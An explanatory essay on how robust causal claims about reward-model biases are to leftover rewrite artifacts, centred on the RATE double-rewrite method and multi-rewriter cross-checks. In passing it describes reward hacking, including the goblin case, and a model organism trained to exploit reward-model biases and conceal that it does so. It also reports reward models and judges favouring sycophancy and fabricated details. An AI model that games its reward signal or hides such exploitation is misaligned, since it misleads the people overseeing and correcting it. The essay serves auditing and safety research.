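# How robust causal claims about reward models are to leftover rewrite artifacts

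## What a causal claim about a reward model says

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers train language models to produce high-scoring responses, so any property of a text that raises the score tends to become more common in what those models write. Researchers try to identify these properties. When they report that a reward model gives higher scores to long answers or flattery, they are making a causal claim. In the case of length, they mean that length itself raises the score and would do so even if nothing else about the answer changed. To test such a claim, they often have another language model rewrite a batch of responses to change only the length or only the flattery. The rewriter usually changes other things too, and these changes may account for part of the measured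 effect. Whether the claim holds depends on how large that part is.

### Where the scores come from and where they go

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and add one that outputs a single number. People then look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model so that its scores make those picks probable under the formula

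$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the person picked, $y_l$ is the other response, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of −5 means nothing on its own, and every claim about what a reward model favours is a claim about a difference in scores.

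One pick reveals little about why a person preferred an answer. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One answer was just "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa, mentioned that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. It was more up to date, but also longer and more hedged, and the data record only that the person preferred it. A reward model trained on many thousands of such picks could end up tracking accuracy, length, hedging or some blend of them.

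Some reward models output a number, and others write out their judgement as text. *RRC* (2026) calls the first kind "discriminative" and the second "generative". The causal question is much the same for both. In *RATE*, which much of the work on rewriting builds on, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) treat the reward as a number but note that their results extend to a model that returns a preference between two responses.

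Developers use a reward model's scores to train language models. An algorithm shifts the language model towards higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Developers also use the scores after training, in best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Some use them to evaluate language models. A quirk in the scores can do harm in any of these uses.

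Quirks are common in reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) found that problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persist in five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, despite earlier work on these problems. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that the open-weight reward model Skywork-V2-8B often favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. An auditor may also meet a language model that exploits such biases and conceals that it does so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave this way in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others could practise detecting it.

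The best-known case from a deployed product is described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal for its optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal scored outputs with the creature words higher than outputs for the same task without them.

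The auditor needs to name the right property because the repair depends on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that deployed reward models rely on several correlated features at once, and that a correction for length is most likely to interact with sycophancy and expressed confidence. A developer who penalises length may just shift the optimisation pressure to one of those. However, Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may never learn to exploit a given bias, because the texts that would trigger it can be very far from anything the model normally writes.

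### The naive comparison

An attribute is the property of a response whose effect on the reward researchers want to measure. They need a description of the attribute and a test for whether a response has it. Reber and colleagues write $W = 1$ for a response with the attribute and $W = 0$ for one without. They let the test depend on the prompt as well as the response, since a recipe that helps answer a question about cooking is useless for one about history.

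The obvious way to find the effect is to label a pile of responses, average the rewards on each side and subtract:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i, y_i)$$

where $R$ is the reward, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ count the responses with and without the attribute.

Reber and colleagues suppose that the attribute is sentiment and that the very negative texts in the data also tend to have more typos. As an invented example, suppose the reward model takes two points off a review full of typos and is insensitive to sentiment. If 60% of the negative reviews and 10% of the positive ones are full of typos, the negative reviews lose 1.2 points on average and the positive ones 0.2. The naive comparison then shows a one-point advantage for positive sentiment, even though typos cause the whole difference. Collecting more reviews would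 make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

Comparing responses to the same prompt is better, but it doesn't remove this problem. Wang and colleagues define such a comparison in an appendix. For each prompt, they subtract the expected reward of responses without the attribute from that of responses with it, then average the differences over prompts. They decided against using it because responses with a rare attribute are hard to sample. But even with unlimited samples, the angrier of two reviews of the same film could also be the sloppier one.

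OpenAI's goblin audit has this same-task form. The signal was meant to encourage playfulness, and answers with goblins in them were presumably more playful than the rest, so the 76.2% figure doesn't show whether the signal favored the word or the playful style. The distinction hardly mattered for OpenAI's immediate purpose, because training on a signal that scores goblin answers higher will tend to produce more goblins in either case, and the company removed the signal. It would matter to anyone who wanted to fix the signal and keep using it.

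### Three treatment effects

What the auditor wants is the change in reward when the sentiment changes and the typos, the topic and everything else stay as they were. To write this down, imagine for each response a pair of texts, $Y(1)$ with the attribute and $Y(0)$ without it, identical in every other way. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in reward across such pairs:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

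where $X$ is the prompt and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the prompts and responses under study. The term comes from medicine, where the treatment is a drug and the two outcomes are a patient's health with it and without it. No patient can both take the drug and not take it, so one of the outcomes is always missing. With reward models the difficulty sits somewhere else. The model will score any text an auditor submits, as often as the auditor likes. What is missing is the other text.

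The same difference can be averaged over only part of the data. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers the responses that already have the attribute, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers those that lack it:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 1\big]$$

$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 0\big]$$

Suppose the attribute is a closing summary, and 80 of 100 responses end with one. Deleting the summary from those 80 lowers the reward by half a point on average, so the ATT is 0.5. The other 20 are curt answers, and adding a summary raises their reward by two points on average, so the ATU is 2. The ATE weights the two by their share of the data, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. All three numbers are correct, but "this reward model favours closing summaries by 0.8 points" doesn't describe either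 group very well.

Reber and colleagues find that the three effects can differ substantially for real reward models, and they recommend choosing among them based on the question being asked. The ATU seems the natural choice for an auditor who worries that training will teach a language model a new habit, because it measures how much reward the model would gain by adding the attribute to responses that now lack it. The choice also affects how much a bad rewrite distorts the estimate.

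### Rewriting and off-target changes

A language model can write the missing text. Reber and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a response and told it to adjust the sentiment or the length but to "change *nothing* else". Wang and colleagues used a longer instruction, which told the rewriter to keep the approximate length, the style and the tone, and to leave existing mistakes alone unless the edit required otherwise. The single-rewrite estimate is the reward of the version with the attribute minus the reward of the version without it, averaged over all the pairs. If the rewrites were perfect, this would be an estimate of the treatment effect.

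Rewrites can make off-target changes, meaning they alter something besides the attribute they were meant to alter. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with an attribute that should make almost no difference to a reward model, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos into 30% of the words of the reviews that did. A review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o needed only to make it start with a consonant, but it also corrected the remaining misspellings, returning "Great to see some of my favorite stars", and the score rose to −5.6. The reward model was almost certainly responding to the spelling, but a direct comparison of the two scores would attribute the two-point difference to the starting vowel.

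Some off-target changes don't bias the result. Another review in the experiment opened with "My girlfriend", and the rewriter changed this to "An ex-girlfriend" so that it would start with a vowel. The edit also implied that the relationship had ended, but the score stayed at −5.2. Only off-target changes that the reward model responds to can bias the result, and these are called rewrite artifacts.

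Asking for smaller edits reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a reviewer gives a film "a 2 instead of a 1" and calls it the worst movie. The rewriter changed only "worst" to "best", so the new review gives the best movie a rating of 2. The edit made the review less coherent as well as changing its sentiment, and the loss of coherence could well affect a reward model's score. Wang and colleagues used several rewriters and filtered for agreement among them, but they still say they cannot guarantee that the attribute is fully disentangled from other changes.

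The bias has a simple form. For a response $y$ and a target value $w$ of the attribute, let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be the rewrite that the auditor gets and $y(w)$ the perfect one that the auditor wanted. Reber and colleagues define the error as

$$\epsilon_w = R(x, \text{Re}(y, w)) - R(x, y(w))$$

In the closing-summary example, suppose that every rewrite also adds general polish worth 0.3 points. Rewriting the curt answers adds a summary, so the polish raises the estimated ATU from 2 to 2.3. Rewriting the other 80 responses removes the summary, so the polish raises the score of the version without it and lowers the estimated ATT from 0.5 to 0.2. The estimated ATE is then 0.62, while the true ATE is 0.8. If the two groups were the same size, the errors would cancel in the ATE, but the estimated ATT and ATU would still be wrong.

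### What "residual confounding" means here

In epidemiology, confounding arises when something influences both the treatment and the outcome, as smoking would if coffee drinkers smoked more than other people and fell ill because of it. Residual confounding is what remains after a study has adjusted for everything it measured, and the usual fear is of a variable that nobody recorded. A reward model leaves no room for a hidden variable of that kind. Its score depends only on the text, meaning the prompt and the response. The writer's mood or education can reach the score only through the words. (A generative reward model may give slightly different verdicts on different runs, but that is chance, and it has nothing to do with the attribute.)

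Researchers who study human readers have to ensure that all the confounding lies within the text, which they can do by assigning readers to texts at random. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) works in this setting and divides each text into the attribute and the "non-focal" language, meaning everything else. In film scripts, for instance, humour tends to come with optimism, so an estimate of the effect of humour that ignores optimism will include part of the effect of optimism.

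A study cannot estimate an attribute's effect by adjusting for the whole text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, explain that the text completely determines the attribute, so two responses with the same text cannot differ in it, and adjusting for everything leaves nothing to compare. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, give the example of a product review, where "loved" and "hated" define the sentiment, while the type of product is something a study should adjust for. A numerical summary of the full review captures both together. Rewriting creates the comparisons that the data lack, but the rewriter may also change things other than the attribute.

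For a claim about a reward model, residual confounding is the bias that remains in the estimated effect after the study's corrections because other features of the text changed along with the attribute. In a rewriting study, those features are mainly rewrite artifacts. Calling them confounders stretches the term a little, because a textbook confounder is present before the treatment, like the typos in the negative reviews, while a rewriter adds polish during the edit. In both cases, the difference in reward reflects several features when it should reflect only one.

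It also differs from the confounding that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe in reward models' training data. For example, medical experts may both ask the questions that draw jargon-filled answers and like such answers more than other people do. A reward model trained on this data then learns a distorted picture of what people prefer.

No study can observe $\epsilon_w$ directly, because that would require the perfect rewrite, which no auditor has. The double-rewrite method rewrites each response a second time in an attempt to cancel the errors, while a sensitivity analysis leaves them in and calculates how large they would have to be to overturn the finding.

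## The view that rewriting twice removes the bias

When an auditor compares a film reviewer's text with GPT-4o's rewrite of it, any change GPT-4o makes by habit, such as fixing the spelling, affects only the rewrite. Reber and colleagues proposed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, so that these changes affect both texts being compared. The rewriter changes the attribute and then changes it back, and the auditor compares the scores of the two rewrites, leaving out the original's score.

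### From one rewrite to two

Take a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ whose attribute has the value $w$, which is 1 or 0. Let $y' = \text{Re}(y, 1-w)$ be the rewrite with the attribute switched, and let $y'' = \text{Re}(y', w)$ be the rewrite of that rewrite, with the attribute switched back. The single-rewrite method compares the original with its rewrite:

$$\tilde\tau = \begin{cases} R(x, y) - R(x, y') & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R(x, y') - R(x, y) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

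The double-rewrite method compares the two rewritten texts:

$$\hat\tau = \begin{cases} R(x, y'') - R(x, y') & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R(x, y') - R(x, y'') & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

The original's reward, $R(x, y)$, appears in both lines of the first formula and in neither line of the second. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Label each response as having the attribute or lacking it. If the dataset has no labels, a classifier can supply them.
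2. Tell the rewriter to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Give the rewriter its own output and tell it to switch the attribute back.
4. Score both rewritten texts and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over the responses that had the attribute to get the ATT, and over those that lacked it to get the ATU. Weight the two by their share of the data to get the ATE.

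For the misspelled review that began "It wsa great", the single-rewrite estimate is −2.0, probably all due to the corrected spelling. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected text to start with a vowel again, it put "It was" back at the front and left the spelling correct. Both rewritten texts scored −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate is zero.

The same reasoning applies to the invented example of the closing summaries, where every rewrite added polish worth 0.3 points. If a second rewrite adds no further polish, both texts being compared have the same extra 0.3 points. Subtracting one score from the other cancels them, so the estimated ATT and ATU return to their true values.

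For any one response, the two methods differ by exactly the change in reward between the original and the text produced by rewriting it twice. If the rewrites were perfect, the second would restore the original and the methods would agree. Reber and colleagues credit Nikolaos Ignatiadis with suggesting rewrites of rewrites as a way to check whether the rewrites are perfect. RATE also uses them to correct the estimate. Both rounds of rewriting for 25,000 film reviews cost Reber and colleagues only about $60.

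### Why the errors should cancel

The formal argument divides everything in a response into three parts:

$$Y = Y(W, Z, \xi)$$

$W$ is the attribute. $Z$ stands for the features that the rewriter leaves alone, such as topic and language. For example, an instruction to make an English review more positive shouldn't change its language to Korean. $\xi$ stands for the features that the rewriter may change without being told to, such as grammar and punctuation.

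One assumption is about the rewriter. If $w$ is the value that the instruction asks for, then

$$\text{Re}(Y(W, Z, \xi), w) \stackrel{d}{=} Y(w, Z, \tilde\xi), \qquad \tilde\xi \sim P_{\text{Re}}$$

where $\stackrel{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Each rewrite sets the attribute to $w$, keeps $Z$, and replaces $\xi$ with a fresh draw from the distribution $P_{\text{Re}}$, which depends only on the rewriting method. This distribution has to be the same whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it. It also has to be the same whether the rewriter starts from a sloppy human text or from its own earlier output. So when GPT-4o shortens an answer, the grammar, formatting and tone should come out the same on average as when it lengthens one.

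The other assumption is about the reward model, whose score must split into two terms that add up:

$$R(x, Y(w, z, \xi)) = g(x, w, z) + h(x, \xi)$$

Here $g$ is the part of the reward that depends on the attribute and on the features the rewriter leaves alone, and $h$ is the part that depends on the features it may change. Neither the attribute nor the accidental changes affect how much the other contributes to the reward. For instance, correct spelling must add as many points to a long answer as to a short one.

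The proof takes only a few lines. Start with a response that has the attribute, $y = Y(1, z, v)$, where $v$ stands for its original spelling, formatting and so on. Let $\tilde\xi$ be the draw from the first rewrite and $\tilde{\tilde\xi}$ the draw from the second. The expected double-rewrite difference is

$$\begin{aligned} \mathbb{E}[\hat\tau] &= \big(g(x, 1, z) + \mathbb{E}[h(x, \tilde{\tilde\xi})]\big) - \big(g(x, 0, z) + \mathbb{E}[h(x, \tilde\xi)]\big) \\ &= g(x, 1, z) - g(x, 0, z) \end{aligned}$$

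The two expectations cancel because both draws come from $P_{\text{Re}}$. Adding $h(x, v)$ to what remains and subtracting it again turns the expression into $R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))$, which is the difference in reward between the perfect pair of texts. The argument for a response without the attribute is the mirror image. The same calculation for the single-rewrite method leaves over the term

$$h(x, v) - \mathbb{E}[h(x, \tilde\xi)]$$

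which compares the original's incidental features with those the rewriter usually produces. For the misspelled review, this term is about −2.

Reber and colleagues conclude that RATE is unbiased, meaning right on average, and that its random error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses. This conclusion also requires a reward that stays within a finite range, independently sampled responses, and a population that contains both kinds of response.

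They describe their two assumptions as sufficient but not necessary, so the errors may cancel even where the assumptions fail. For example, suppose typos lower the score more in a medical answer than in a film review. The additive formula rules out this interaction between $\xi$ and $Z$. But the two rewritten texts share a topic and have the same spelling on average, so the extra penalty still cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

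An interaction between leftover artifacts and the attribute itself is harder to dismiss. If good formatting raises the reward more for long answers than for short ones, RATE measures the effect of length among texts formatted the way GPT-4o formats them, which may differ from the effect among the originals. A defender of the method could reply that the effect among rewrites is often more useful to know. During training, a reward model mostly scores the output of language models, which probably looks more like GPT-4o's rewrites than like hastily typed film reviews.

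The cancellation also fails if the rewriter's accidental changes depend on the direction of the edit. If shortening an answer makes its prose crisper and lengthening it does not, any reward for crispness stays in the estimate, no matter how much data is collected.

### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues first tested the method by varying the share of words that were misspelled in reviews starting with a vowel. An open reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, scored each text as a response to "Write a movie review:". The true effect of starting with a vowel should stay near zero however many typos the reviews contain. As the typos increased, the naive comparison and the single-rewrite method both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

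For the second test they replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small model trained to classify text as positive or negative. It takes in a text and returns a number, just as a reward model does, but the number should depend on sentiment and hardly at all on length. They sorted film reviews into long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative ones, and drew eleven datasets from these groups. In the first dataset, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. The share of long reviews among the positive ones then rose by five percentage points at a time, until in the last dataset every positive review was long and every negative one was short. Each dataset had the same size. (The paper gives it as 9,374 reviews, though the group sizes it lists add up to 9,148.)

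As the correlation grew, the naive estimate of the effect of length climbed steeply. Both rewriting methods gave estimates close to zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted further below zero while RATE's did not move. One explanation that fits is that GPT-4o made the sentiment of each review clearer, so positive reviews became slightly more positive and negative ones slightly more negative. These shifts cancel when the groups are balanced, but when all the long reviews are positive and all the short ones negative, both shifts push the single-rewrite estimate down. If this explanation is right, clearer wording raises some reviews' scores and lowers others', which is another violation of the additive formula that does not harm RATE.

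The third test used a real reward model, ArmoRM, and 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, complexity and three other qualities. Reber and colleagues measured the effect of helpfulness while they raised the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, again in eleven steps. The true effect is unknown, but it should be positive and shouldn't depend on which responses are in the dataset. The naive estimate grew with the correlation. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied less.

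These results are good evidence against the naive comparison, and the vowel test is good evidence against a single rewrite, but they provide less evidence about whether rewrites in both directions have the same side effects. Making a review start with a vowel usually means changing a word or two, and there is little reason to expect that edit to differ from its reverse in any way that matters. Shortening and lengthening a review probably do have different side effects, but DistilBERT may not respond to them, because crispness and formatting matter little for classifying sentiment. The HelpSteer test combines a demanding edit with a reward model that responds to many features of a text, but it would not detect an error of constant size. If some side effect of making a response less helpful always lowered its score by an extra 0.01 points, the estimate would be off by 0.01 in all eleven datasets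 and would look stable.

### What the method finds in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several reward models near the top of RewardBench, a public benchmark. They measured the effects of length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment, and expressed each effect in standard deviations to compare models with different scales. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment.

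Auditors worry most about length, and the paper's boldest conclusion is that much of the reported length bias may be an artifact of naive evaluation. Longer answers in a dataset are often better in other ways, and a naive comparison attributes the whole difference in reward to length.

A single rewrite can mislead in the same direction. In one of the paper's examples, taken from a collection of online requests for simple explanations called ELI5, someone asked why it feels good to shake one's limbs after stretching. The original answer was about 70 words long and scored 0.113 with ArmoRM. GPT-4o expanded it to almost 120 words, and the score rose to 0.127. GPT-4o then shortened that version to fewer than 60 words, and the score rose again, to 0.138. The estimated effect of greater length on this answer's score is therefore +0.013 with a single rewrite and −0.011 with a double rewrite.

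The paper also lists scores for eight randomly sampled ELI5 answers. Across these answers, the single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length averages about 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimate about 0.002. Eight answers are too few to be conclusive, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if the argument is correct.

RATE's smaller estimates of the effect of length have another possible explanation. The naive comparison is between answers that people wrote long and answers that people wrote short, which may differ by hundreds of words. GPT-4o added fewer than fifty words to the answer about stretching. If rewrites typically change length by less than the gap between the two groups, the estimated effect will be smaller even where the reward per extra word is the same.

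NCSOFT built its OffsetBias reward model to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. A naive comparison of the two models suggests that the correction worked well. According to RATE, there was less length bias to correct, and the improvement was smaller than the naive comparison suggests. NCSOFT may also have inadvertently made its model penalise other attributes, such as complexity, which a developer relying on the naive comparison could miss.

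Single and double rewrites also gave noticeably different estimates for these models, which Reber and colleagues take as evidence that the second rewrite is crucial. The difference does show that rewriting a text and then rewriting it back changes the reward, so the single-rewrite estimates can't be accepted without correction, but it doesn't show that the second rewrite corrects them by the right amount.

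There is some reason to doubt that rewriting twice removes the bias for helpfulness. The paper's appendix includes a helpful summary of a conversation about treatments for anxiety, which ArmoRM scored at 0.164. Told to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. Told to make this text more helpful, GPT-4o couldn't restore the lost details. It replied as if to a user, asking for more details about what help was needed regarding pills, and that scored 0.040. The single-rewrite estimate for this response is 0.117 points in favour of helpfulness, but the double-rewrite estimate is slightly negative because it compares the two rewrites, neither of which is helpful.

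The appendix samples eight responses for helpfulness, and seven of them started out helpful. In three of those seven, the second rewrite, which should have restored the helpfulness, scored lower than the unhelpful first rewrite. Failures like these pull the estimated ATT towards zero, and they may account for part of the gap between the naive and double-rewrite estimates of helpfulness. The ATU should be less affected, since it starts from an unhelpful response and the rewriter only has to add information and then remove it.

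### Later use and stated limits

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied RATE to four reward models and three language models used as judges. They studied five attributes, with 100 questions for each: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o answered every question, rewrote its answer to strengthen the attribute, and then rewrote the result to weaken it. The researchers counted how often each model preferred the strengthened version and asked people to judge the same pairs.

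The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. So some preference for length survived the double rewrite, at least relative to people's preferences. This is compatible with the finding that naive evaluations exaggerate length bias, because a count of wins doesn't measure the size of each difference in reward, and most of the reward models were different. The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also favored sycophancy much more, choosing the more agreeable version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

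The study applies RATE but doesn't test it, because it includes no single-rewrite estimates for comparison. GPT-4o also wrote the original answers as well as the rewrites, so the originals already had its spelling and formatting. A single rewrite would therefore probably have introduced less bias than it does with human reviews, leaving less for the second rewrite to remove.

Some of the instructions, however, make it hard to believe that both directions had the same side effects. The length instructions are symmetrical, requiring only a longer or a shorter answer, but the vagueness instructions are not. The prompt that made an answer specific again also required GPT-4o to go deeper into one aspect and to keep roughly the length of the vague version, while the prompt that made it vague set no limit on length. Bharadwaj and colleagues also print an instruction to remove flattery where the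 instruction to remove structure belongs. This is presumably a misprint, since GPT-4o would otherwise have had no reason to remove the lists.

Other researchers try to keep off-target changes small instead of making them cancel. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that looks for behaviours a reward model favours. To test each behaviour, the system edits a pair of responses, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one.

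A language model first quotes the short passages that show the behaviour, and the rewriter edits only those passages unless the answer would otherwise stop making sense. *VoirDire* (2026), which concerns language models used as judges, takes a similar approach. It treats the difference between a judge's scores for a pair of texts as the sum of the intended change, any accidental change to the quality being evaluated, any other unintended change, and noise. Checks on the rewrites then have to keep both kinds of unintended change small relative to the intended one. Neither approach needs the unintended changes to be equal in both directions, but any that remain still affect the result.

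Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective, because there is no ground truth to compare it with. In their experience, it isn't hard to judge quality by reading the texts, and they recommend doing so repeatedly and adjusting the instructions. For example, GPT-4o often answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, so they added a sentence telling it not to. They also avoided datasets in which the attribute made no sense for some of the responses. They leave a more formal way of validating rewrites to future work.

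They also note that even a correct RATE estimate measures only how a reward model responds to an attribute. It remains unclear how much that response will affect a language model trained on the scores.

An auditor who doubts that the errors cancel in a new setting can repeat the experiments with artificial correlations and see whether the estimate changes. This would reveal an error that varies with the mix of responses, but it would reveal a constant error only if the auditor knew the true effect. In a summary for lay readers, Reber and colleagues write that rewriting twice "helps reduce potential measurement errors", a more modest claim than the theorem's. The paper does not quantify how much error could remain if the two assumptions fail.

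## The view that control edits and cross-checks are enough

Some researchers run tests that a finding caused by a rewrite artifact would probably fail, and accept a finding that passes. They neither cancel the artifacts nor estimate how large they could be. In a cross-check, several rewriters make the same edit, and the researchers see whether the effect persists. With a control edit, they make a change that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase, and see whether changing the attribute has a larger effect than the control edit does.

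### Three rewriters and a vote

Wang and colleagues relied on cross-checks in their search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models generate user prompts for each. Six open models, the smallest with about a billion parameters, answered the prompts. Another language model looked at the answers and their scores and proposed attributes that might explain the high scores. Over five rounds, the system tested these proposals, kept the most promising and generated variations on them.

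They measure the strength of a bias by the average difference in reward between versions of a response with and without the attribute. To exclude sensible preferences, they also show each pair to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call the attribute a bias only if the reward model scores responses with it higher on average and Claude picks the version with it less than half the time. Adding emojis lowered Skywork-V2-8B's score by 2.20 points on a broad mix of prompts, and adding bold type raised it by 0.39.

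Most original responses lacked the attributes in question, so Wang and colleagues saved money by generating only rewrites that added them. The version without the attribute is therefore usually the original response. This makes their measure a single-rewrite estimate, close to the ATU, so other changes the rewriter tends to make can affect it.

Their main protection is to use more than one rewriter. GPT-5 mini did all the rewriting during the search, but for the final tests Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also made the same edits. Models from three companies should share fewer mistakes, so an effect that appears with several of them is more likely to come from the attribute. Reber and colleagues used only GPT-4o, as did Bharadwaj and colleagues, so a habit of that model could affect all their results.

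Seventeen candidate biases, from 7 of the 20 topics, reached the final test on new prompts. Wang and colleagues calculated a p-value for each rewriter separately, put the three in order so that $p_1 < p_2 < p_3$, and used

$$p_{\text{pc}} = 2p_2$$

This is called a partial conjunction test, and its result can be small only if at least two rewriters show the effect. If at most one rewriter shows a real effect, at least two of the p-values reflect only chance, and the factor of 2 allows for the smaller of those being low by luck. The result was then multiplied by 17, because 17 candidates were being tested, and had to be below 0.01. Claude's choices had to pass the same kind of test.

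Ten of the 17 passed on both counts, including unsourced quotations from named officials, claims that the assistant keeps learning from its conversations, and triple spaces between words. Three more passed for the reward model but not for Claude. For example, Claude showed no preference for or against answers ending in "Hope this helps!"

The effects of some of the candidates on the score, by rewriter, were:

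| Attribute | Rewriter 1 | Rewriter 2 | Rewriter 3 | Passed for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 | yes |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 | yes |
| Advice to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 | yes |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | +1.87 | +1.57 | +0.12 | yes |
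| Simulated report of a web search | +2.68 | +0.19 | +0.67 | no |
| Terms from cognitive psychology | +2.22 | +0.42 | +0.24 | no |
| Long bullet points in lists of TikTok ideas | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 | no |

The last three rows are the best evidence for cross-checks. An auditor who used only Rewriter 1 would have reported all three as biases, with effects of two to six points.

Rewriter 1 also gave the largest effect for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. The paper names GPT-5 mini first, so Rewriter 1 is presumably GPT-5 mini. If so, the way the search selected attributes would explain the pattern. It kept attributes for which GPT-5 mini's edits scored well, which favours those that GPT-5 mini happens to add in a way the reward model scores highly. The search didn't use the other two rewriters to select attributes.

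Disagreement between rewriters doesn't prove that an effect was an artifact, because the rewriters may also add an attribute to different degrees. Only 77.3% of the rewrites that should have had long bullet points had them.

The rule is also lenient because it requires an effect from only two of the three rewriters. For three of the ten biases that passed, one rewriter's effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues allow this because one rewriter might have made a mistake, but the rewriter that disagrees could be the one that made the clean edit. For the advice to gather evidence, the other two might share an artifact worth about two points. Claude's choices suggest the quality of these edits varied. It picked the version with the advice in 32%, 55% and 11% of pairs for the three rewriters, which ranks them in the same order as the reward model's scores do. Some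 of the reward may therefore be for how well the advice was written.

### Checking the pairs themselves

Wang and colleagues also ran four checks on the pairs of texts. To test fidelity, they had GPT-5 mini judge whether each rewrite contained its intended attribute. For 16 of the 17 attributes, more than 90% of rewrites did. This check shows that the rewriter made the intended change, but it doesn't measure what else the rewriter changed.

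To test whether the rewriters gave consistent results, they compared the change in score for the same answer across rewriters and found a correlation of about 0.5 between each pair. A real effect that is larger for some answers than for others could produce this correlation, but a shared artifact could too. They also compared the overall distributions of score changes for four attributes. For triple spacing, the distributions were almost identical across rewriters. For claims of continuous learning, which a rewriter can phrase in many ways, the differences between each pair of rewriters were statistically significant.

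The rubric check comes closest to a test for artifacts. GPT-5 mini rated from 1 to 10 how well each rewrite kept everything else the same, and 95% to 99% of rewrites got a 9 or 10, depending on the rewriter. Its own rewrites got the highest share of these scores. But a 9 still allows minor unnecessary changes, and a change that GPT-5 mini rates as minor may affect the reward model's score. Skywork-V2-8B adds more than a point for extra spaces, so it may also respond to a reworded phrase.

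Finally, a language model guessed which attribute distinguished the texts in each pair. Another model rated 93% of the guesses as essentially or exactly right. This shows that the intended change was the most noticeable one, but the texts could also have differed in several smaller ways.

### Triple spaces and invented details

The triple-spacing result began by chance, when a typo in one of the sampled answers prompted the system to propose spelling and typographical errors as an attribute. These errors lowered the score, but variations on the idea led to extra spaces and then triple spaces, which raised it. Claude picked the triple-spaced version in only 2% of pairs.

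This is probably the finding least vulnerable to artifacts, because the edit requires no judgement. An auditor who distrusted all three rewriters could write a short script that replaces every space with three spaces without changing the words.

However, the effect depends heavily on the topic. Wang and colleagues found it while studying questions about politics, then measured it on all 20 topics. It ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails and was clearly negative for seven topics, so Skywork-V2-8B does not favour triple spacing in general. Using more rewriters would not have revealed this, since they would all have edited answers to the same political questions.

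The result about made-up content is harder to interpret. One topic consists of questions about plausible events that never happened. When Wang and colleagues told the rewriters to add specific but false details about the event, the score rose by 2.52 ± 0.51 points. Claude picked the version with the false details in 15.6% of pairs.

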